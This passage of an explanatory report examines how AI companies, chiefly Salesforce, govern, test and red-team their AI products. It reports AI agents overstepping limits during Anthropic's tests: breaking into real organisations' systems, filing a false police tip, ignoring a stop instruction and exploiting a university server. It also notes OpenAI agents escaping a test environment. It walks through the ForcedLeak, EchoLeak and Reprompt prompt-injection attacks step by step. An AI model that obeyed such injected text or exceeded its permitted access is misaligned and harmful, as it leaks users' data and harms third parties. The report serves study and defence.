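3. Supporting and monitoring that work.
4. Giving the board assurance, from inside the company and where appropriate from outside, that the process is adequate.

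These resemble the three lines of defence, with a board overseeing them. The code also asks companies to give the people who assess risks enough resources and independence. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against model developers since August 2026.

The safety chapter covers only models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

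By a rough calculation, Salesforce's own models have been far below these limits. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. The xGen model that Salesforce released in 2023 had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.5 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took 6 × 7 billion × 1.5 trillion, or about 6 × 10²² operations. This is roughly 1/160 of the European threshold and 1/1,600 of the Californian one, so Salesforce could build a much larger model without reaching either.

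California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, how they review those assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and what internal governance they use to enforce the process. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

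The law doesn't require a company to give its testers a veto, but it protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report such dangers inside the company. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law would not protect a Salesforce tester who complained about the email to Ruth, even if Salesforce were a frontier developer.

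The newest promises come closest to requiring all three lines of defence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed an agreement with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They agreed to put controls on their frontier models, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive reports from all of them. The committee must also make sure the company fixes any problems.

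The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Neither Microsoft nor Salesforce signed it. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signers agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. They aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, so it is too early to say whether the committees will have much effect.

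| Rule | Is it binding? | Does it reach Salesforce? |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | No | Yes, Salesforce signed |
| NIST framework | No | Yes, by choice |
| ISO 42001 | No, but an outside body can certify compliance | Yes, by choice |
| EU code, safety chapter | Voluntary, but linked to binding duties | No, only developers of the most capable models |
| SB 53 | Yes | No, only frontier developers |
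| White House accord, 2026 | No | No, only the six signatories |

Other laws do apply to Salesforce. The EU's AI Act has separate requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and they can apply to a company that has never trained a frontier model. Salesforce has signed the voluntary EU AI Pact, pledging to identify which AI systems will probably count as high-risk. An AI agent that only sells software probably wouldn't, but one that a customer adapted for recruitment might.

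Ordinary laws on privacy, discrimination and misleading advertising matter too. A company could face legal trouble for falsely telling customers that an ethics bug can block a launch. A leaked contract may breach a promise of confidentiality. If the agent regularly offered women worse terms than men, discrimination law could apply in some places, even if the ethics office had approved the launch.

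## How well these arrangements have worked

Companies publish little about whether their testers find the serious faults in AI systems, or whether anyone acts on what they find. Much of the evidence comes from outsiders who broke into finished products and from employees who talked to reporters.

### ForcedLeak in Salesforce's Agentforce

On 28 July 2025, Noma Security, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems, told Salesforce that an attacker could steal customer records from Agentforce. Noma called the flaw ForcedLeak. The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10 on a standard scale, where 9 or above is critical.

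The attack began with Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that puts a form on a business's website and files whatever a visitor types as a new lead. The attacker filled in the form and hid instructions in the description box, which had room for 42,000 characters. When an employee later asked the agent about that lead, the agent read the description, followed the instructions, looked up other customers' details and put them into the web address of an image. When the image loaded, the details went to the attacker's server.

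Salesforce used a list of approved web addresses to defend against the last step. But one domain on the list had expired, and Noma's researchers bought it for $5, as an attacker could have done.

Any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on was exposed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce took back the expired domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents. Noma says this happened on 8 September, six weeks after its report. In a statement printed by Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, a spokesperson said the patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

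Salesforce's ethics office had foreseen this kind of attack in its review of the sales agent, published five months before Noma's report. But a sales tool is meant to look up leads, so the filter for off-topic requests might easily let such an instruction through.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that reads a worker's email and files. Microsoft finished the patch in May, and Aim published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

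The attacker sent the victim an email containing instructions worded as if for a human reader. When the victim later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot found the email while searching for relevant material. Following the instructions, it put sensitive information from the victim's files into an image address, and the browser sent the information out when it tried to load the image, without the victim having to click on anything.

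*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack, traces how it got past several defences in turn:

- Microsoft's filter for injected prompts didn't recognise the email as an attack.
- Copilot removed suspicious links from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common format.
- The browser would load images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to Microsoft Teams, and it would fetch the attacker's address on Copilot's behalf.

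SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes the flaw, which Microsoft recorded in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw and that nobody had used it to take customers' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. The case study also found no sign of real attacks.

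In January 2026 the security company Varonis published a related attack, Reprompt, on the consumer version of Copilot. The victim had to click once on a genuine Copilot link whose address contained the attacker's instructions. Copilot's protection against leaking data applied only to the first request, so the instructions told it to do everything twice. A tester who tried each request only once would have seen Copilot refuse and missed the flaw. Microsoft had also patched this flaw by the time Varonis published.

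### What an escaped fault says about the testers

These cases show some of what the internal teams missed, but they are not enough evidence to conclude that the teams are ineffective.

Microsoft had built a defence against each stage of EchoLeak, but outsiders combined the gaps in those defences into a single attack. A team that checks guardrails one at a time can find each of them reasonably sound and still miss a route through all of them. This is the argument for red team operations that start from an attacker's goal rather than test a single component.

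The expired domain is a more ordinary failure. Checking that a company still owns the addresses it trusts takes no knowledge of language models, and a script could do it every night. Like the old video software that Microsoft's red team once found in an AI application, the domain belonged to the part of the product that testers may neglect when they see their job as testing AI.

Both patches also left the underlying weakness in place. Salesforce blocked the route by which data left, but its agent could still treat a stranger's text as an instruction. That same autumn, NVIDIA's red team named links and images that send data to outside servers as one of its three main problems, so this route was well known by then. The next attacker will look for another route, perhaps an email the agent is allowed to send.

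Outsiders can't tell whether the internal testers missed these flaws or found them but couldn't get them fixed, or how many others they caught. A team with two published flaws could have stopped 98 of 100 serious faults, or none of two. Companies rarely publish what they catch before release, partly because a description of an old fault can help someone attack a similar product. Salesforce is a partial exception. It reported nearly 60 findings from its fuzzai tool, but without severities, readers can't tell how many were serious.

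A company can estimate how many faults its testers have missed by using a method biologists use to count fish. Two teams test the same product independently. Suppose the internal team finds 20 serious faults and an outside team finds 10, with 8 on both lists. The outside team found 8 of the internal team's 20, or 40%. If it found 40% of all faults, the total is 10/0.4 = 25. The two teams found 22 between them, so about three remain. The estimate will be too low if some faults are easier to find than others, because both teams will tend to find the same ones. It would still be more informative than a count of red-team exercises, and a company that already hires outside testers has most of the data it needs.

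### A fall of 35%, and a fall from 69% to 4%

In its filing to the G7 scheme, Salesforce says its testing before launch cut toxic, biased or unsafe outputs by 35% in a marketing feature. It says the testing also reduced biased outputs from 69% to 4% in a project with a partner that installs its software.

The second claim at least gives a starting rate, but it omits the number of outputs tested. If both tests used the same number, the smallest that fits the percentages is 26, with 18 biased outputs before the changes and one after. With so few outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the final rate runs from about 0.1% to 20%. If the partner checked 1,000 outputs and found 40 biased ones, the interval is roughly 3% to 5%. In either case, the improvement is too large to be plausibly due to chance. But a customer deciding whether to release the product to the public would care whether one output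 in 25 is biased or one in five.

The starting rate of 69% is also surprisingly high. A product that produced biased text in more than two-thirds of normal uses would be close to unusable, so the testers may have chosen prompts that tend to draw out bias. That is a sensible way to test a fix, but it would mean that neither percentage describes what ordinary users would see.

The 35% figure is weaker, and how much it shows depends on the number of outputs tested. If bad outputs fell from 20 in 100 before the changes to 13 in 100 afterwards, that would be a 35% fall, but chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about one time in ten even if the changes had no effect. With 1,000 outputs in each test, chance would very rarely produce a 35% fall.

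The figure could be misleading even if the sample was large, because the bad outputs may have differed in severity. If 18 of the 20 bad outputs were tactless and two were abusive, removing seven tactless ones would give a 35% reduction and leave all the abuse. Salesforce scores its risks by severity as well as frequency, so it presumably has the information to rule this out, but it didn't include that information with the figure. Whatever their severity, about two-thirds of the bad outputs remained.

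Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. When a developer calls a model safer than the last one, it means the model scored better on tests that somebody built. Anthropic develops the Claude models and was also writing about its own practice. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports that Anthropic also warned that single-prompt tests can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A model may answer properly at first, then give harmful information after the user rephrases the request a few times. Salesforce doesn't say whether its two figures come from single prompts or longer exchanges.

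The figures are evidence that Salesforce's testers found problems and that the products were changed, but they are poor evidence of how safe the products became.

### When the tests themselves did harm

An offensive security team has rules about what it may attack. In 2026 Anthropic found that some of its own tests had needed stricter rules. The tests measured what Anthropic's own frontier models could do, so the case differs from a Salesforce product review. But anyone who tests an agent with internet access can have the same problem.

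The first incidents happened during tests of Claude's hacking ability. An outside partner had built the tests and told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the test environment was connected because of a misunderstanding between the partner and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Claude broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, stopped all such tests the same day and announced three incidents a week later.

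Anthropic's first review missed one of four break-ins. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did in a test. In August, while collecting material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI, they found a set of transcripts that the search had left out, which contained the fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious. Using Claude was probably unavoidable because there were too many transcripts for people to read, but it meant that Anthropic was relying on one of its models to check the others.

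On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a second group of incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The oddest involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model that Anthropic had told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect.

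Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in or giving personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. In another test, the instructions told Haiku to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. When a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, ran into an error in a university's online analysis tool, it found a flaw in the server and used it to run the calculations itself.

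Anthropic calls most of this behaviour persistence, meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped, and judges the real-world impact minimal. The Philadelphia tip went into a spam folder, and no detective saw it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them nine days later, on 7 October. The department called the delay unacceptable.

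Google's AI Red Team is allowed to attack only systems that its parent company owns. A similar rule would have kept Haiku off the police website but made the test less realistic. Nobody seems to have had the job of asking, before the test began, which systems the model could reach and who would be hurt if it reached them. An ethics office asks similar questions about a product.

Anthropic started looking after OpenAI admitted that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. Anthropic's own safeguards did not prompt the search. Since then, Anthropic has cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations, dropped some tests and rebuilt others to run offline. It has also built a classifier to detect when a model is trying to break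 out of a test. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

These repairs are sensible, and Anthropic published failures that outsiders might never have discovered. It is hard to know how many other companies would find similar failures by reading their own transcripts.

### Microsoft closes an ethics team

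Finding a fault achieves little if the product team can ignore it. The best-documented disputes of this kind come from Microsoft.

In March 2023 Microsoft dismissed its whole Ethics and Society team as part of a round of 10,000 job cuts. Schiffer and Newton (2023) reported the closure in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, for the newsletter Platformer. The team helped designers and engineers apply the company's principles to product decisions. It had about 30 members in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 reduced it to seven.

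The team had warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could damage the livelihoods of artists whose styles it imitated. The team suggested blocking prompts that named living artists. According to Schiffer and Newton, Microsoft began releasing the tool in test countries without adopting these suggestions. Microsoft replied that it had changed the tool before launch to address the concerns.

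Microsoft also said it was still investing in responsible AI and had increased the number of people working on it in its product teams and its Office of Responsible AI. Its later record partly supports this, since the Office survived and the AI Red Team grew. But the people it dismissed were the ones who worked with designers while products were being developed. A central office with a written standard can check that someone has filled in a form, but it is less likely to be involved when someone first suggests a feature.

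The other dispute concerns the safety board that Microsoft shared with OpenAI. In *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024), Roose of The New York Times reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing containing an early GPT-4 in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests used GPT-4. It later acknowledged that some of those tests had mixed in results from an early version of the model, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

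People in India were using the product, and strange replies from a chatbot are as unpleasant in a trial as after a launch, even if the trial may have seemed too small to need the board's approval. The case also shows that if engineers can switch a product on for some users without a record of the board's approval, a release gate works only when they remember to seek approval and choose to do so.

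### A chief ethicist's approval at Meta

Meta adopted bad rules for its chatbots despite an ethics review. In August 2025, Horwitz of Reuters described an internal document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what the chatbots could acceptably say. The rules allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child and to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

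Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said it had removed the examples in question, which it called wrong and inconsistent with its policies. It removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them.

No published account explains what the chief ethicist had read or whether anyone objected. The ethicist may have read only a few of the 200 pages closely, or may have disagreed earlier and accepted a compromise. Giving an ethics officer the right to refuse approval would not have helped here, because the officer approved the rules. Many parents would have spotted the problem, which is a reason to show such rules to people outside the company before they become public.

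### The 2026 letter from Salesforce employees

Salesforce employees wrote to Marc Benioff in February 2026 to object to the company having US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) as a customer. Federal agents had shot and killed two US citizens in Minneapolis the month before.

Mint, citing the broadcaster CNBC, reports that the employees wanted Salesforce to cancel its active pitches to ICE for enforcement and hiring, tell its staff what it had already supplied to the agency, and pause or prohibit AI systems that would help ICE to expand. The second request shows that employees did not know what one of Salesforce's most controversial customers was doing with the company's tools.

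Benioff made matters worse that week at a company event in Las Vegas, where he asked employees who had travelled from abroad to stand, then joked that ICE was keeping track of them. *Marc Benioff’s ICE ‘Joke’ Sparks Huge Community Backlash* (Martin, 2026) describes the anger that followed on the company's internal message boards and among independent consultants who work with its products. Martin asked Salesforce for comment but printed no reply.

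Fortune's *Marc Benioff Is ‘Proud’ of Salesforce Employees Protesting Contracts With Border Authorities* (2018) reported that Benioff told employees he was proud of them for speaking up. He kept working with the border agency. About twice as many employees signed in 2026 as in 2018, but Salesforce had more than doubled in size, so signers were about 2% of staff both times.

In those eight years Salesforce had built an ethics office with a policy team, an advisory council and a written policy for AI, but employees still made the same kind of protest again. The policy breach that the letter's writers feared, according to TechTarget, would also be hard to prove. A system that only ranks tips from the public for an officer to read might comply with the company's ban on automated decisions with legal effects, even if the officer usually acts on the top-ranked ones.

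Nobody outside Salesforce knows what its ethics office advised about the pitch to ICE, so it would be unfair to say the company ignored the office. The office may have objected and been overruled, or approved the pitch with conditions. It may also never have seen the pitch, because its reviews begin when a product team submits a request, and selling an existing product to a new customer can happen without one. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses process covers systems built for particular customers, so someone is at least responsible for raising questions about them.

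Other companies have come under similar pressure. Semafor's *Corporate leaders face employee pushback over ICE ties* (2026) mentions complaints by staff at Google and Palantir. Capgemini, a French technology company, announced that it would sell the US subsidiary that held its ICE contract. A sale is a much stronger response than a review, but the contract would pass to the buyer.

### New managers and job cuts at Salesforce

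Both of Salesforce's testing organisations had changes in senior leadership around the same time. Brad Arkin, the chief security officer, left at the end of January 2026 after about two years, and Iain Mulholland joined from Google to replace him, according to People Matters. A new security chief can change what an offensive security team works on, and the renamed adversarial AI team that Salesforce was recruiting for later in the year may be an example.

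In February 2026 Salesforce cut just under 1,000 jobs. *Salesforce Lays Off Nearly 1,000 Employees in Early 2026 Cuts* (Semjonova, 2026) lists marketing, product management, data analytics and the Agentforce team among those affected. The ethics office isn't on the list, and in May the company published its second annual report on the office's reviews. But the reviewers depend on product managers to fill in questionnaires and attend kickoff meetings, and when a product manager leaves, a promise to fix something in the next version may be forgotten.

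Paula Goldman remained head of the ethics office, but her position in the company changed. In 2019 she reported to the chief equality officer. Salesforce's *Paula Goldman, EVP, Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer*, a press page updated in February 2026, also describes her as an executive vice president of Product. The Product role brings her closer to the people who decide what to build, which probably helps her staff hear about products early, but it also places the reviewers inside the part of the company whose work they review.

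### What ethics staff tell researchers

News reports tend to cover the worst cases. Interview studies are a better guide to ordinary working life, although the people who agree to talk may be unusually frustrated or committed.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). The interviewees said that much of this work was reactive, with companies acting when they feared terrible publicity, and that individuals often took on ethical questions in addition to their official jobs. Metcalf and colleagues had heard similar accounts of outside pressure two years earlier. Employees whose bonuses depend on shipping a feature put those bonuses at risk if they spend a week examining its possible harms.

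In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues studied technology workers responsible for putting AI ethics into practice. They found that companies' ethical policies often had little connection with what happened to products, and they identified obstacles much like those in the cases above. Work was scheduled around product launches, so ethical concerns tended to look like delays. Companies rewarded what they could measure, and harm to people is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on, since a reviewer who has won an engineering manager's trust has to start again when the manager moves. Workers who raised problems took a personal risk, which was greater for people from marginalised groups.

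Salesforce's practice of filing ethical problems as bugs is a reasonable way to partly address these problems, because a bug report stays on file after a reorganisation. Microsoft's practice of placing champions in each division is another, because colleagues already have some trust in them. Neither arrangement does much for someone who thinks the whole product is a mistake. Both studies came out before companies began selling AI agents in large numbers, so the balance of power may have shifted in either direction since then.

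### Is red teaming security theatre?

In a 2024 study, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues surveyed company red-teaming exercises and the research literature. They accept that companies may do useful work in private, but say that presenting red teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on security theatre. This is the security expert Bruce Schneier's term for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer.

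A company can truthfully tell customers that it has red-teamed a product even if the testers spent only two afternoons trying known jailbreaks and the product team fixed only the easy ones. The customers may imagine a determined attack on everything that could go wrong. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues propose questions for companies to answer before and after an exercise, including what threat the testers had in mind, what resources and expertise they had, and who would learn the results. Readers could answer few of these questions from Salesforce's published figures.

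Practitioners' claims for their work are more modest than those in the advertising. Bullwinkel and colleagues, from the Microsoft team that does this testing, write that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. Testing can't guarantee that a system is safe, but a company can keep finding and repairing faults until an attack costs more than it is worth. By this standard, EchoLeak doesn't prove that Microsoft's testing was for show. The attack took skill to build because it had to get past several defences, and a worse-defended product would have leaked to a less skilled attacker.

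The defence is persuasive for security flaws, where attackers weigh the expense of an attack against the reward. It is less persuasive when an agent insults Ruth, who isn't spending money to attack anything. For harms like that, the useful test is whether findings change products. Salesforce removed the ready-made settings from its complaints agent for government bodies after a review, and Microsoft accepted a worse image generator to reduce the chance of unwanted pictures of children. Both changes had a commercial cost, which makes it unlikely that the testing was only for show. But the companies chose to publish these examples, and customers can't find out how many similar recommendations were put off to a later version.
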